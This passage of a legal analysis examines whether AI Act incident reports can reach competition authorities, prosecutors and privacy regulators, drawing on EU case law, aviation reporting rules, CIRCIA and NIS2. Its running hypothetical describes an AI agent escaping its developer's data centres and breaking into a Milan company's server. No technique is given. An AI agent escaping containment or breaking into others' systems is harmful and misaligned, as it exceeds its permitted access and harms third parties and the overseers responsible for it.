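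In December 2026 the Commission brought Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the DMA, according to Euronews' *EU brings Amazon and Microsoft cloud services under Big Tech rules* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, signalled further investigations into AI and cloud services and raised the possibility of extending the rules so that customers could use competing cloud providers at the same time, according to The News International's *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (2026). An exclusive contract between an AI developer and Amazon or Microsoft would be directly relevant to any such extension.

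### Joint work with data protection authorities

The Commission's competition department and the EDPB have also worked on how their rules overlap. In October 2025, the Commission and the EDPB (2025) published draft guidelines on the DMA and the GDPR for consultation, and plan to finalise them in 2026. The work follows the Meta v Bundeskartellamt judgment, which required competition and data protection authorities to cooperate.

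The draft describes the two laws as complementary but with "different purposes and objectives". In a dispute about AI Act material, a developer could cite this to argue that laws with complementary goals can still have different purposes, so information collected to supervise an AI model does not count as collected for competition enforcement just because both activities protect the public.

Article 36(3) of the DMA already allows audited descriptions of consumer profiling to be used under privacy law. This is the DMA's most useful link to that law, and it needs no guidelines. The EU would have to amend the AI Act to make AI Office files on models available in the same way.

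### The exclusive cloud deal

Suppose the annex to the developer's incident report shows that the developer must train and run all its models on one partner's cloud until 2032, and that the partner may not offer similar capacity to two named rivals. An AI Office official reads the annex and tells a colleague in the competition department about these terms.

The written rules on models do not clearly forbid this. If the developer volunteered the annex, it would also struggle to argue that the Office had misused a power to obtain it. The competition department could then request the contract from the developer and its cloud partner. The partner would have to answer a request made by formal decision even if the developer had promised to keep the terms secret.

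An exclusive contract is not illegal in itself. The competition department would have to examine its effects, including how much computing capacity rivals could buy elsewhere and how long the restriction lasted. The department would probably look most closely at the promise not to supply two named rivals. If the partner were Amazon or Microsoft, the Commission could also check the deal against the Digital Markets Act.

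The developer might defend the contract by claiming that only this partner's data centres were secure enough for its models. The rest of the incident report would then be relevant, because it describes an agent escaping from those same data centres. The competition department could not easily get this account elsewhere, and might want to use the report as evidence and not only as a lead. The developer would object that it wrote the report for the AI Office. It would have a respectable argument based on professional secrecy, but no written clause to rely on.

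The Italian competition authority might also hear of the deal from Italy's cybersecurity agency. If the developer had sent the annex to that agency too, the agency might consider the deal worth reporting to the Commission and the competition authority under Article 74(2). The developer could object that the agency had received the annex because of an incident with a model, not through market surveillance. By the time anyone settled that question, the competition authority would already have read about the deal and could have requested the contract.

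## Prosecutors and criminal courts

A prosecutor who wants to know how the agent in the hypothetical file broke into another company's server would normally start with the developer. National criminal procedure lets the police search offices and seize the company's copy of an incident report, and the AI Act does not prevent this. But the developer's staff and servers may be outside the EU, or the developer may have deleted the logs. The prosecutor may then turn to an authority that has a copy, and the rules depend heavily on whether that authority is the AI Office in Brussels or a national regulator.

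### Files held in Brussels

The police cannot search the AI Office without the EU's consent. Article 1 of Protocol No 7 to the EU treaties, on the EU's privileges and immunities, makes the EU's premises inviolable, and Article 2 does the same for its archives. The protocol has the same rank as the treaties, so it prevails over national criminal law.

In *European Commission v Republic of Slovenia* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's archives cover all documents, of any date or type, that EU institutions or their representatives have produced or received in performing their duties and that relate to the EU's activities. The AI Office's copy of an incident report therefore becomes part of the archives as soon as the Office receives it.

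Officials also need permission to testify about what they learned at work. Under Article 19 of the EU's Staff Regulations, the Commission may refuse permission only if the EU's interests require it and the refusal would not expose the official to criminal consequences.

AI Office officials do not appear to have a general duty to report crimes to national prosecutors. EU law requires the Commission to report fraud against the EU budget to the European Public Prosecutor's Office, but that duty would rarely cover a break-in by an AI agent.

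All these protections exist to benefit the EU rather than the developer. The Commission can waive them even if the developer objects, and is sometimes required to do so.

### The fish market case

In the 1980s an investigating judge in Groningen was examining a forgery charge against the managers of a fish market in the Dutch port of Lauwersoog. They had apparently run a black market alongside the official one, in breach of Dutch rules implementing European fishing quotas. Commission inspectors had visited Dutch ports during those years, and the judge wanted to read their reports and perhaps question the inspectors.

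The Commission refused, and would not name the inspectors. It argued that the reports were purely internal, that releasing them could damage its relations with member states, and that inspectors would work less effectively if they might have to testify. It offered to write its own account of the facts and let some staff give evidence, but the judge did not accept its conditions.

In *J. J. Zwartveld and others* (1990), the Court of Justice of the European Communities ruled largely against the Commission. It held that the EU's immunities have a "purely functional character", meaning that they prevent interference with the EU's work and independence but do not excuse its institutions from cooperating sincerely with national courts. The Commission had to produce the reports and let its inspectors testify unless it could show the Court "imperative reasons" for refusing.

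The Commission then argued that national authorities, not the Commission, were responsible for prosecuting individuals, and that it had to protect people who might face proceedings because of the reports. In a second order in *J. J. Zwartveld and others* (1990), the Court accepted that the Commission may refuse in order to protect the rights of third parties or its ability to do its job, but found that it had produced no evidence of harm to either. The Court also narrowed the judge's request to the four reports that concerned Lauwersoog and allowed the inspectors to testify only about the contents of those reports.

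### Asking for an AI Office file

*Zwartveld* gives a criminal court a real chance of obtaining an incident report from the AI Office. The Court based the Commission's duty partly on the fact that the Dutch case concerned breaches of European rules. A hacking case could meet that condition, because national hacking offences implement Directive 2013/40/EU. A manslaughter case after an accident involving AI has a weaker link to EU law. But the condition may matter less now. In the Slovenian case, the Court let national authorities request protected documents for an investigation into abuse of power at a central bank, and did not ask whether the suspects had broken EU rules.

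The Commission's best reason for refusing to release a report would probably be that developers will report less if their reports end up in criminal courts. It made a similar argument about its fisheries inspectors and lost for lack of evidence. The AI Office might do better because it depends much more on what companies tell it, but it would need to show the Court how releasing that particular report would harm its work.

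Business secrets are a more conventional reason, since the developer is a third party whose rights the Commission may protect. In *Postbank* (1996), the EU's lower court held that professional secrecy does not prevent the Commission from giving documents to national courts, but that it must take precautions to protect confidential information. The Commission could therefore remove the cloud annex from the hypothetical file and send the account of the break-in.

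Under Article 75a(4) of the AI Act, a judge asked to authorise an AI Office inspection may ask why the Office suspects an infringement, how serious it is and how the company was involved, but may not demand information from the Office's case file. The rule concerns whether an inspection is arbitrary or excessive, so the Commission would have a weak argument for using it to withhold case-file information from a judge investigating a crime. It also covers only inspections of companies whose AI systems the Office supervises.

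For those systems, a stronger objection is that Article 75a(8) limits use of the information to AI Act purposes, with no exception for criminal cases. The duty of sincere cooperation comes from the treaties and outranks the Act, but a court would probably try to reconcile the two, for example by asking the prosecutor to obtain the same facts from the company.

It is also unsettled whether a criminal court could rely on everything it received. The judge in *Zwartveld* wanted reports written by the Commission's inspectors. A developer could cite *Spanish Banks* to argue that its compelled answers are different from those reports and can be used as evidence only under an express provision.

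### Copies held by national authorities

Prosecutors will usually find it much easier to get a copy from a national authority. They can request or seize documents under national law, and in many countries officials must report possible crimes to them without being asked. For instance, Bird & Bird's *EU* notes that competition authorities may inform prosecutors of possible crimes and in some countries must do so.

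The best-known duty of this kind is in Article 40 of France's Code of Criminal Procedure. It covers all public authorities and officials, and requires them to send the prosecutor the relevant documents as well as the tip. Other countries are less strict:

| Country | Do officials have to report crimes they learn of at work? | Can an authority refuse to give prosecutors its files? |
|---|---|---|
| France | Yes, apart from the most minor offences | Only for a legitimate reason; professional secrecy alone is not enough |
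| Italy | Yes, if the offence can be prosecuted without a complaint from the victim; failing to report is itself an offence | An official can claim official secrecy in writing, but prosecutors can check the claim and seize the documents if it is unfounded |
| Germany | No general duty, but an authority considering an administrative fine must hand over the case if it finds signs of a crime | Yes, if the highest responsible authority declares that disclosure would harm the public good |
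| Austria | Yes, if the offence concerns the authority's own field, with some exceptions | Only if a duty of confidentiality expressly binds criminal courts too, or for overriding public interests that it explains in detail |

An Austrian authority would struggle to rely on the AI Act's confidentiality rules, because they do not expressly bind criminal courts. A German authority has more room to refuse, but it needs a formal high-level declaration, which a ministry might be reluctant to make for the sake of one company.

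These duties make it risky for a developer to assume that a report to a national regulator will stay confidential. A French official who reads that an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers may have to inform the prosecutor, even if the developer has fixed the problem and the regulator would prefer not to pass the matter on.

### Do national copies belong to the EU's archives?

In July 2016 Slovenian investigators searched their country's central bank. They suspected staff, including the governor, of abusing their powers while restructuring a bank in 2013. Under court orders, the investigators took all the governor's emails and everything on his computers from 2012 to 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) protested that some of the documents belonged to its archives.

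Slovenia replied that a document leaves an institution's archives once the institution sends it to a third party. The Court did not reject this general argument, but held that national central banks are not third parties in relation to the ECB, because they form a single system with it and the governors of euro-area central banks sit on its Governing Council. Documents linked to the system's tasks therefore remained part of the ECB's archives when they were in Ljubljana. Slovenia had broken EU law by seizing them without permission. The Commission could not identify a single protected document, but the Court inferred from the number of documents seized and the governor's job that some must have been protected.

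A national market surveillance authority is much less closely tied to the AI Office than a national central bank is to the ECB. It takes its own decisions, and its head does not help run the Office. Slovenia had warned that a broad definition of archives would turn ministers' computers across Europe into EU property, and the Court answered that its ruling rested on the "particularly close relations" between the ECB and the central banks. The EU's archives therefore probably do not include a report that a developer sends directly to a national authority or, in most cases, information that the Office has sent to that authority.

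Documents that national officials collect for the Office may be an exception. Article 75a(5) of the AI Act lets a national authority carry out an inspection "on behalf and for the account of the AI Office". The authority's officials could then count as representatives of the Office, and the Court's definition of archives expressly includes representatives' documents. If a prosecutor seized the records of such an inspection, the Commission would have a good case that they were protected as archives.

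Even then, the prosecutor could ask the Commission to waive protection. If the Commission refused, the national authorities could ask the EU courts to order access, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-316/19 Commission v Slovenia* (2020). The Court acknowledged that having to ask first might sometimes harm an investigation, but did not think the Slovenian search had needed to be a surprise. It did not decide whether Slovenian courts could use the documents as evidence, so a developer could not assume that an unlawfully seized report would be excluded from a trial.

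### Whose duties does Article 78(4) preserve?

Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, "the parties concerned" keep any duty they have to give information under national criminal law. The Act does not define "the parties concerned".

Article 78(4) of the AI Act preserves the obligations of "the parties concerned" to provide information under national criminal law. These parties could be the companies that supplied the information to the regulator. On that reading, a developer cannot refuse to answer the police because it has already given the information to a regulator in confidence. But Article 78 does not stop a developer from revealing its own secrets, so an exception for developers alone would achieve very little.

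The phrase more plausibly includes everyone who has a duty of confidentiality under the article, such as officials and outside experts. Recital 167 of the Act supports this reading, because it describes the people who must keep information confidential as "all parties involved in the application of this Regulation". The EU's 2017 medical devices regulation has almost the same exception, which also follows a duty of confidentiality that binds all the parties who apply the regulation.

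The choice of reading makes little difference for national officials, because the earlier part of the same paragraph already preserves the rights and obligations of member states and "their relevant authorities" to exchange information. That should cover a French regulator's duty under Article 40. The choice matters more for private experts who test models for the Commission, because that part does not mention them. On the wider reading, an expert summoned by a French court could not refuse to testify merely by citing Article 78, although the Commission might object that the expert's documents belonged to its archives.

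The criminal-law exception preserves only obligations, so an official who wants to inform a prosecutor but has no duty to report needs another legal basis. The exception also cannot override Protocol No 7 to make national criminal law binding on the Commission. It is an exception only to the first three paragraphs of Article 78, so it does not affect the purpose limit in Article 75a(8).

### Confessions passed to Austrian prosecutors

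The closest precedent for a transfer from a regulator to a prosecutor is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* (2025), in case C-2/23. Two Austrian construction companies had confessed to a cartel in July 2019 in return for a lower fine. Prosecutors were separately investigating them and many others for rigging bids for public contracts between 2006 and 2020, an offence that carries up to three years in prison.

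In 2021 the prosecutors requested and obtained the files of the cartel court and the competition authority, including the companies' confessions. The authority granted the request in a day. In December the prosecutors told the police to make further enquiries based on what they had learned. CEE Legal Matters' *Austria* reports that Austrian prosecutors usually ask for copies of such files when they and the competition authority are investigating the same conduct.

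The companies argued that EU law protected their confessions against everyone, including prosecutors. The Court disagreed on most points:

- National law may require competition authorities to give prosecutors their files, including confessions, as long as this does not undermine the effectiveness of EU competition law.
- The special protection for confessions does not cover supporting documents or the information in them.
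- Other suspects in the criminal case may see the confessions to defend themselves, but victims who want damages may not.

This is bad news for developers. EU law protects cartel confessions much more carefully than incident reports, and prosecutors can still obtain them.

A developer could try to use the Court's proviso by arguing that sending incident reports to prosecutors would make companies report less, which could undermine the AI Act just as disclosing confessions could undermine competition law. The Court accepted that companies might not confess if they feared disclosure. But unlike cartel members, who can choose to stay silent, developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents. The developer would therefore have to argue that fear of prosecution makes reports vaguer, which is plausible but harder to prove than a fall in the number of reports.

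Under the ruling on victims, the company whose server the agent attacked may be able to read the criminal file and use it to sue the developer. The Court denied victims access to cartel confessions because a directive specifically protects those confessions. No such directive protects incident reports, so a victim could base a damages claim on a report that the developer gave to a regulator in confidence.

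### Self-incrimination

EU law limits what authorities may force a company to say. In *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, a 1989 case about a price-fixing investigation, the Court let the Commission ask who had attended meetings and demand the related documents. But the Commission could not ask for details of "every step or concerted measure" the companies had considered or taken to support their prices, because that would have forced Orkem to admit the infringement that the Commission had to prove.

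In the hypothetical file, the AI Office can therefore probably order the developer to state when the agent reached the internet and to hand over its risk assessments, but probably not to explain why it failed to take adequate precautions.

Individuals have a wider right to stay silent than companies do. In *DB v Consob* (2021), Italy's securities regulator had fined a man €50,000 for refusing to answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that people may refuse to answer if their answers could lead to criminal liability or to an administrative penalty severe enough to count as criminal. The narrower rule in *Orkem* applies only to companies. An engineer questioned during an AI Office inspection could therefore refuse to answer some questions that the employer would have to answer.

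These two cases are about refusing to answer, but a prosecutor is more likely to receive answers that the developer has already given. The European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996) is more relevant to that situation. Government inspectors had forced Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the drinks company Guinness, to answer questions about a takeover, and prosecutors then used the transcripts at his trial. The court found that this made the trial unfair, but held that the right against self-incrimination does not extend to material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant.

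This distinction would leave much of an incident report unprotected. The activity logs and the cloud contract existed before anyone asked for them, so prosecutors could use them. The developer would have a stronger argument for protecting the passages where it explains its mistakes, though it is unclear how far companies can rely on a judgment about an individual.

The main issue is whether the developer was compelled to disclose the information. The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to report "relevant information" about serious incidents, and they can be fined if they don't, so a court could treat the core of a report as compelled. It is less clear whether the root cause analysis is compelled, because only the voluntary Code of Practice spells out that requirement, and a prosecutor could argue that the developer chose to sign it.

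Answers to information requests raise the same problem. When the AI Office sends a simple request about a product it supervises, Article 75a(3) requires it to tell the company that a reply is voluntary. A company that replies will find it hard to claim later that the Office forced it to incriminate itself. It has a much better claim if it waits for a formal decision, so cooperating promptly may leave it with less protection in a criminal court.

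Employees can be less protected than the company. If the incident report names an engineer who ignored a warning, the engineer did not write the report, so using it at their trial would not obviously violate their right to silence, even if the developer got their account by threatening dismissal.

### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

A criminal investigation in Paris is already running alongside the Commission's proceedings about the same AI product. It began on 12 January 2025, when prosecutors received reports from a member of parliament and a senior official at a French public institution. According to the prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025), both reports concerned the suspected use of X's algorithm for foreign interference. The official's report appears to have been made under Article 40, although the office did not specify its legal basis. Prosecutors gathered material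 from French researchers and several public institutions before bringing in the gendarmerie that July.

The investigation later grew to include Grok. Hendrix (2026), in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*, dates this to November 2025, after Grok wrote posts in French questioning the use of gas chambers at Auschwitz. Sexualised images of real people followed in the new year. In a February statement, the Parquet de Paris (2026) attributes the expansion to further reports about how Grok worked on X.

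On 3 February 2026, investigators searched X's Paris offices. The EU police agency Europol supported them but did not explain how, according to PBS News' *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*. X denied any wrongdoing, and Elon Musk called the search a political attack. He did not attend an interview scheduled for 20 April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

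On 6 May prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges. The Parquet de Paris (2026) listed suspected offences including complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images, sexual deepfakes, unlawful processing of personal data and denial of crimes against humanity. It asked the judges to place Musk, the former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. The judges had apparently not done so for Musk by late August, when Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* that the head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section was calling for that step in a forthcoming book.

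The Commission's case about Grok rests on the Digital Services Act rather than the AI Act, but it involves a very similar disclosure. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, the European Commission is examining whether X met its duty to assess the risks of Grok's features and send the Commission a report before adding them to the platform. Such a report would interest the Paris judges because it could show what X knew about the risk of sexual deepfakes before the images appeared.

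No transfer of files between the Commission and the Paris investigators is publicly documented. The prosecutors attribute the case to reports made to the justice system, and Hendrix lists Europol but not the Commission among the authorities involved. This is weak evidence that nothing was exchanged, because French criminal investigations are secret by law. But the prosecutors did not need a Commission file to start, because Grok's posts were public and the prosecutors could search X's offices themselves.

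Investigating judges may now have more reason to ask the Commission for X's risk assessment. They are the kind of authority that won in *Zwartveld*, and X's conduct may have broken EU law as well as French law, so the Commission would need a good reason to refuse. There is no publicly documented case of an AI Office file reaching a prosecutor, but the Office has had enforcement powers for only four months.

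### The break-in at the Milan server

Suppose the company that owns the Milan server goes to the police, and an Italian prosecutor opens an investigation. The developer has sent an incident report to Italy's cybersecurity agency, the ACN, and a longer version to the AI Office.

The prosecutor may already have heard from the ACN. In Italy, prosecuting unauthorised access to a computer system normally requires a complaint from the victim, but prosecutors can act without one in more serious cases, such as when the intruder damages the system. An ACN official who read about such damage would probably have to report it. It is doubtful that anyone committed a crime, because hacking requires intent and no person told the agent to break in, but officials must report suspected offences without first deciding whether anyone is guilty.

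The prosecutor could then demand the ACN's copy of the report. The ACN might claim official secrecy, but the AI Act would give that claim little support, and the report is almost certainly not part of the EU's archives. If the developer had included the cloud annex, the prosecutor would probably get that too.

The AI Office's file is harder to obtain. It might contain the developer's later answers about who had approved the test and what they knew about the risk. An Italian judge could cite *Zwartveld* and ask the Commission for these answers. The Commission would probably limit its reply to the Milan break-in and leave out the cloud deal. If it refused, the judge could go to the Court of Justice. But the Groningen judge in *Zwartveld* waited 28 months for a final order, so most prosecutors would rather send the developer a list of questions.

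At trial, the developer could try to exclude its explanations on the ground that they were compelled. It would have a fair chance of excluding answers it gave in response to a formal decision, but a poor chance of excluding anything it had volunteered. The logs would stay in evidence either way. An internal email in which an engineer had warned that the agent could reach the internet probably would too.

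## Rules that bind every authority that receives a report

When a developer reports an incident under the AI Act, its protection depends on the law that governs each authority that later receives the report. Lawmakers in other fields have tried to write protections that bind every recipient. EU cybersecurity law, by contrast, requires one regulator to alert another.

### Aviation safety reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers, aircraft engineers and some ground staff have 72 hours to report events that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. Most report to their employer, which passes the details to the national authority or the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The reports go into an EU database, and *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* controls what anyone may do with them.

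Under Article 15 of that regulation, member states, EASA and aviation organisations may not "make available or use" the information to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose except aviation safety. Because the article names member states, not just their aviation authorities, it would arguably also bind a competition official who obtained a report.

Article 16 adds protection for individuals:

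- Member states may not start proceedings over unpremeditated or inadvertent infringements that they learn of only through a report.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use the report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions.
- Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report says.

The ban on proceedings also prevents an authority from using a report as a lead, because it applies even if the authority later collects its own evidence. But it covers only infringements that came to light "only because" someone reported them. If a passenger complained about the same event, the authority could bring proceedings. The regulation does not specify who has to prove how the authority found out about the infringement.

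These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk when that disregard causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Aviation authorities can still take any action needed for safety, such as grounding an aircraft, and victims can still sue under national law.

The protections are weakest in criminal cases. The ban on proceedings is subject to national criminal law, and the ban on using reports as evidence covers criminal trials only in countries that choose to extend it. For these cases, Article 15(4) requires aviation and judicial authorities to make "advance administrative arrangements" that balance justice against the continued supply of safety information. Prosecutors and aviation authorities should therefore have agreed how to handle reports before an accident puts them under pressure.

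The protection also applies when information is shared outside government. A manufacturer or researcher who wants data from the EU database must state a purpose, use the data only for that purpose, and get written consent before passing it on. According to EASA's *Occurrence Reporting*, the agency gives only employees who work directly with the reports access to its own system.

The rules seem to help. The European Commission (2021) found that the regulation had increased the number of reports and improved the quality of the data. But the regulation also required organisations to set up voluntary reporting systems, so the legal protection may not explain all of the improvement. The same evaluation found that most member states still needed to improve their arrangements with judicial authorities.

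An AI version would face two further problems. In aviation law, a "reporter" is a human being, and most of Article 16 protects people, not companies. A rule copied from it might protect an engineer who made an honest mistake during the agent test in the hypothetical file, but protect the developer much less. Anonymity would also work badly, because only a few companies develop the most capable AI models and a reader could often guess which one had filed a report. EU Monitor, which reproduces a Commission review of the regulation, notes that readers can sometimes identify those involved from the circumstances described in an anonymised report, especially in small organisations.

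### Accident investigations and the balancing test

Another aviation law, Regulation (EU) No 996/2010, covers accident investigations. Under Article 14 of the consolidated text, witness statements, investigators' notes, draft reports and cockpit recordings are for safety investigations only. However, a court or other competent authority can release them for another lawful purpose if the benefits outweigh the harm to that investigation or any future one. It may release only what is strictly necessary.

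In England, for example, the police asked the High Court for material held by accident investigators after a vintage jet crashed onto a road during an air show at Shoreham in August 2015, killing eleven men. In 2016 the court released cockpit footage but refused to release what the pilot had told the investigators, because people might speak less freely to investigators if the police could read what they said.

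Under the same approach, a prosecutor would probably get the activity logs in the hypothetical file but not the developer's explanation of its mistakes. That result is sensible, but the developer would have to write its report without knowing how a court would rule.

The regulation also requires investigators who suspect deliberate interference with an aircraft to inform the competent authorities immediately and share the relevant information, subject to Article 14. If one country sends protected records to another for a different purpose, the receiving authorities must consult the sender before processing or disclosing the records. The AI Act requires consultation only before disclosure.

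The UK goes further in binding people who later receive a record. *The Civil Aviation (Investigation of Air Accidents and Incidents) Regulations 2018* (2018) applies the duty to respect Article 14 to inspectors, other officials and "any person" to whom they have made a protected record available. A police officer who received a witness statement would therefore have to respect Article 14's limits personally.

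A 2019 evaluation for the European Union surveyed people who work with the regulation, and 29 of 40 respondents agreed that protecting sensitive information had helped safety investigations. But according to nearly half of responses, tensions with judicial investigators persisted. The Commission had started 18 infringement procedures because member states were slow to make the required arrangements between authorities. The survey measured opinions, so it is only weak evidence that witnesses became more candid.

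### American cyber incident reports

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the broadest protection of any law considered here. It will require companies in critical sectors to report serious cyber incidents to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

The duty has not started yet. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and that the rule it sent to the White House on 1 October 2026 was still pending there on 10 November. The rule's text was not public when the law firm Wiley Rein discussed the rule in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026).

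The protections are already in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information obtained "solely through reporting directly to the Agency" to regulate a company or take enforcement action against it. No court or regulator may admit into evidence the report or any document, including drafts, that the company created only to prepare it.

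The bar on regulatory use probably also prevents a regulator from opening an enforcement case because of a report, since that is a way of using it. But the word "solely" means the regulator can still act on the same facts if it learned them from a newspaper or its own inspection. The evidence rule likewise does not protect logs and emails that the company would have had anyway.

There are three important exceptions:

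- Federal investigators may use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising out of the incident.
- The bar does not apply to a regulator that expressly lets companies meet its own reporting requirements by reporting to CISA.
- If a company fails to report and then ignores CISA's questions or answers them inadequately, CISA can issue a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, it may give what it obtains that way to prosecutors and federal regulators for enforcement.

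The subpoena exception gives companies a reason to report on time, though those that answer CISA's initial questions still get full protection. The AI Act may have roughly the opposite effect, because answers a company volunteers are harder to keep out of a criminal trial than answers it is compelled to give.

The exception for regulators that accept CISA reports could become important if the government succeeds in reducing duplicate reporting. Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) quotes the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule into existing requirements. If more regulators accept a report to CISA in place of their own form, companies will fill in fewer forms, but more regulators will be able to use what companies report. The loss to companies is limited,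 because those regulators would otherwise have received their own reports.

CIRCIA was also written mainly for victims. When a hospital reports a ransomware attack, someone else normally committed it. In the hypothetical file, though, the developer's own agent carried out the attack. Read literally, the exception for criminal investigations would allow American investigators to use such a report against the company that filed it, although they could not introduce the report itself as evidence.

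### NIS2 and the duty to alert privacy regulators

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, covers organisations such as energy companies, hospitals and cloud providers. If a cybersecurity authority finds, while supervising one of them, that the organisation has broken its security or reporting duties in a way that can lead to a notifiable personal data breach, Article 35 requires the authority to inform a data protection authority without undue delay.

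The duty applies only once the authority has become aware of an infringement, so an incident alone does not trigger it. The article requires the authority to inform the data protection authority, but not to send it the company's report. It places no limit on what the data protection authority does next, and a short warning may be enough for that authority to start its own investigation.

NIS2 instead bars the cybersecurity authority from fining the company if the data protection authority has already fined it for the same conduct, though the cybersecurity authority can still order it to improve its security. Under Article 23, notifying an incident does not in itself increase a company's liability, but this gives little protection if the notification describes a failure for which the company was already liable.

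Italy's cybersecurity agency, the ACN, also enforces NIS2. If NIS2 covers the company that owns the Milan server in the hypothetical file, and the ACN finds that poor security let the agent in, the ACN may have to alert the Italian data protection authority. The alert would concern the company's security, but it would almost certainly lead the authority to ask about the developer's agent too.

### The proposed single entry point

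In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, to be run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company could file there once to meet its reporting duties under several laws, including NIS2, the GDPR and the EU's law on digital resilience in finance. The proposal does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it did not list AI Act incident reports among those it would cover.

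As proposed, the entry point would mainly change where companies file reports, not which authorities are entitled to them. It could still affect what regulators learn, because a company using a shared form would depend on the system to send each answer to the right regulator. A company that writes separately to a cybersecurity regulator and a privacy regulator can tell each only what that regulator's law requires.

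If the EU later added AI Act reports, it would have to decide whether each recipient could use the whole report for its own purposes. CIRCIA shows that a central reporting system can come with a rule on how reports may be used, but that the rule may stop applying to regulators that rely on the system for their own reports.

### Sandboxes under the AI Act

The AI Act has one rule that protects companies from being fined by several authorities at once. It applies in regulatory sandboxes, where a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision before selling it.

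Under Article 57(12), authorities may not fine a participating company for breaking the AI Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection covers fines under another law only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance.

Suppose a company tests a recruitment tool in a sandbox, and a data protection authority helps to supervise the test and advises on the GDPR. If the tool breaches the GDPR even though the company followed the advice, the company should not face a GDPR fine. A competition authority that took no part could still fine it under competition law. The authorities keep their power to stop the test, and the company remains liable for any damage to other people.

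Article 57(12) restricts fines but not the use of information, so an authority could still use what it learned in the sandbox as a lead in another case. It also would not help the developer in the hypothetical file, because that developer tested its agent in its own laboratory rather than in a sandbox. The rule is still a useful model because one authority cannot give away another's powers. A company gains protection under a law only if the authority that enforces that law has taken part.

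### Choosing what to prohibit

The five laws differ most in whom they bind and in how they treat leads:

| Law | Who has to comply | Main protection | Use as a lead | Criminal cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 376/2014 | Member states, EASA and aviation organisations | No use to assign blame, or for purposes other than safety | Barred for inadvertent infringements | National criminal law can override the ban on proceedings |
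| Regulation 996/2010 | Anyone holding the listed records | No use outside safety work | Barred unless a competent authority approves disclosure | A court can release records after weighing the harm |
| CIRCIA | All levels of US government | No regulatory use against the company; no use of the report as evidence | Probably barred for regulators | Federal investigators may use reports, but not as evidence |
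| NIS2, Article 35 | Cybersecurity authorities | No second fine for the same conduct | Allowed | Not covered |
| AI Act, Article 57(12) | Authorities that enforce the AI Act or took part in the sandbox | No fines | Allowed | Not covered |

A ban on passing on the report is the easiest rule to check, because officials either sent the document or did not. It is also the least selective, because it blocks useful sharing too. If the AI Office could not tell anyone about the break-in at the Milan server, the Italian data protection authority might never learn that the logs contained personal data.

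A rule against using a report as evidence still lets authorities warn each other, but it barely limits a regulator that can demand the same documents from the developer. Barring authorities from using the report as a lead protects the developer more, but words such as "only" and "solely" in the rule can lead to disputes about where an authority first heard of an incident.

None of these laws prevents authorities from obtaining the underlying facts. The dividing line in the Shoreham case might work well for AI incidents. An authority would then be able to obtain logs, contracts and emails that already existed, but not the analysis that the developer wrote for the safety regulator.

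The exception for serious crime needs a threshold. Aviation law denies protection for wilful misconduct and the worst kinds of negligence, whereas CIRCIA lets investigators use a report to investigate any crime arising from the incident. An exception as broad as CIRCIA's would work badly for AI incidents, because almost every break-in by an AI agent looks like a crime until someone establishes that no person intended it.

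### The case for sharing, and the case for protection

Data protection authorities have argued for more sharing for years. In 2016 the European Data Protection Supervisor proposed a "digital clearing house" in which privacy, consumer and competition authorities could discuss cases that concerned them all. The EDPB's July 2026 call for a legal basis for sharing goes further by including confidential information. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, has also long wanted these authorities to work together more closely.

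Their best argument is that the people harmed by an incident have no say in whether the developer gets protection. A safety regulator can make a developer fix its test environment, but it has no general duty to defend the rights of the users whose conversations ended up in the logs. If the privacy regulator never hears about the incident, those users may have nobody acting for them. Supporters of protection can reply that a warning is enough, as under NIS2, and that the privacy regulator can then ask its own questions. But a warning also shows the privacy regulator where to investigate, so supporters who make this reply give up most of what developers want.

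Aviation law makes reporting compulsory and still protects the people who report, because someone who is legally required to report may still not be frank. The preamble to the aviation regulation specifically mentions the fear of self-incrimination. This is a good answer to another argument for sharing, that developers of the most capable models need no reward for reporting serious incidents because they have to report them anyway.

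The comparison is imperfect because a pilot who reports a mistake may be risking a career, while an AI company can pay lawyers and absorb some fines. The company may also have more reason to hide a fault that affects every product built on its model. There is therefore a stronger case for protecting the engineers who describe what went wrong than for protecting the company's profits.

Supporters of protection also argue that safety regulators depend on information that only developers have. This is true of many AI incidents, but it is a reason both to protect reports and to share them. If the developer has the only account of an incident, a frank report is especially valuable to the AI Office. Withholding that report from a privacy regulator or prosecutor also does more harm than it would in aviation, where investigators have wreckage, radar records and witnesses as well.

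The more persuasive position is probably a compromise in which other authorities would learn quickly that an incident has happened but could not use the developer's own analysis against it. It is uncertain whether this would make reports franker. There is some encouraging evidence from aviation, but none yet from CIRCIA.

### What authorities could agree among themselves

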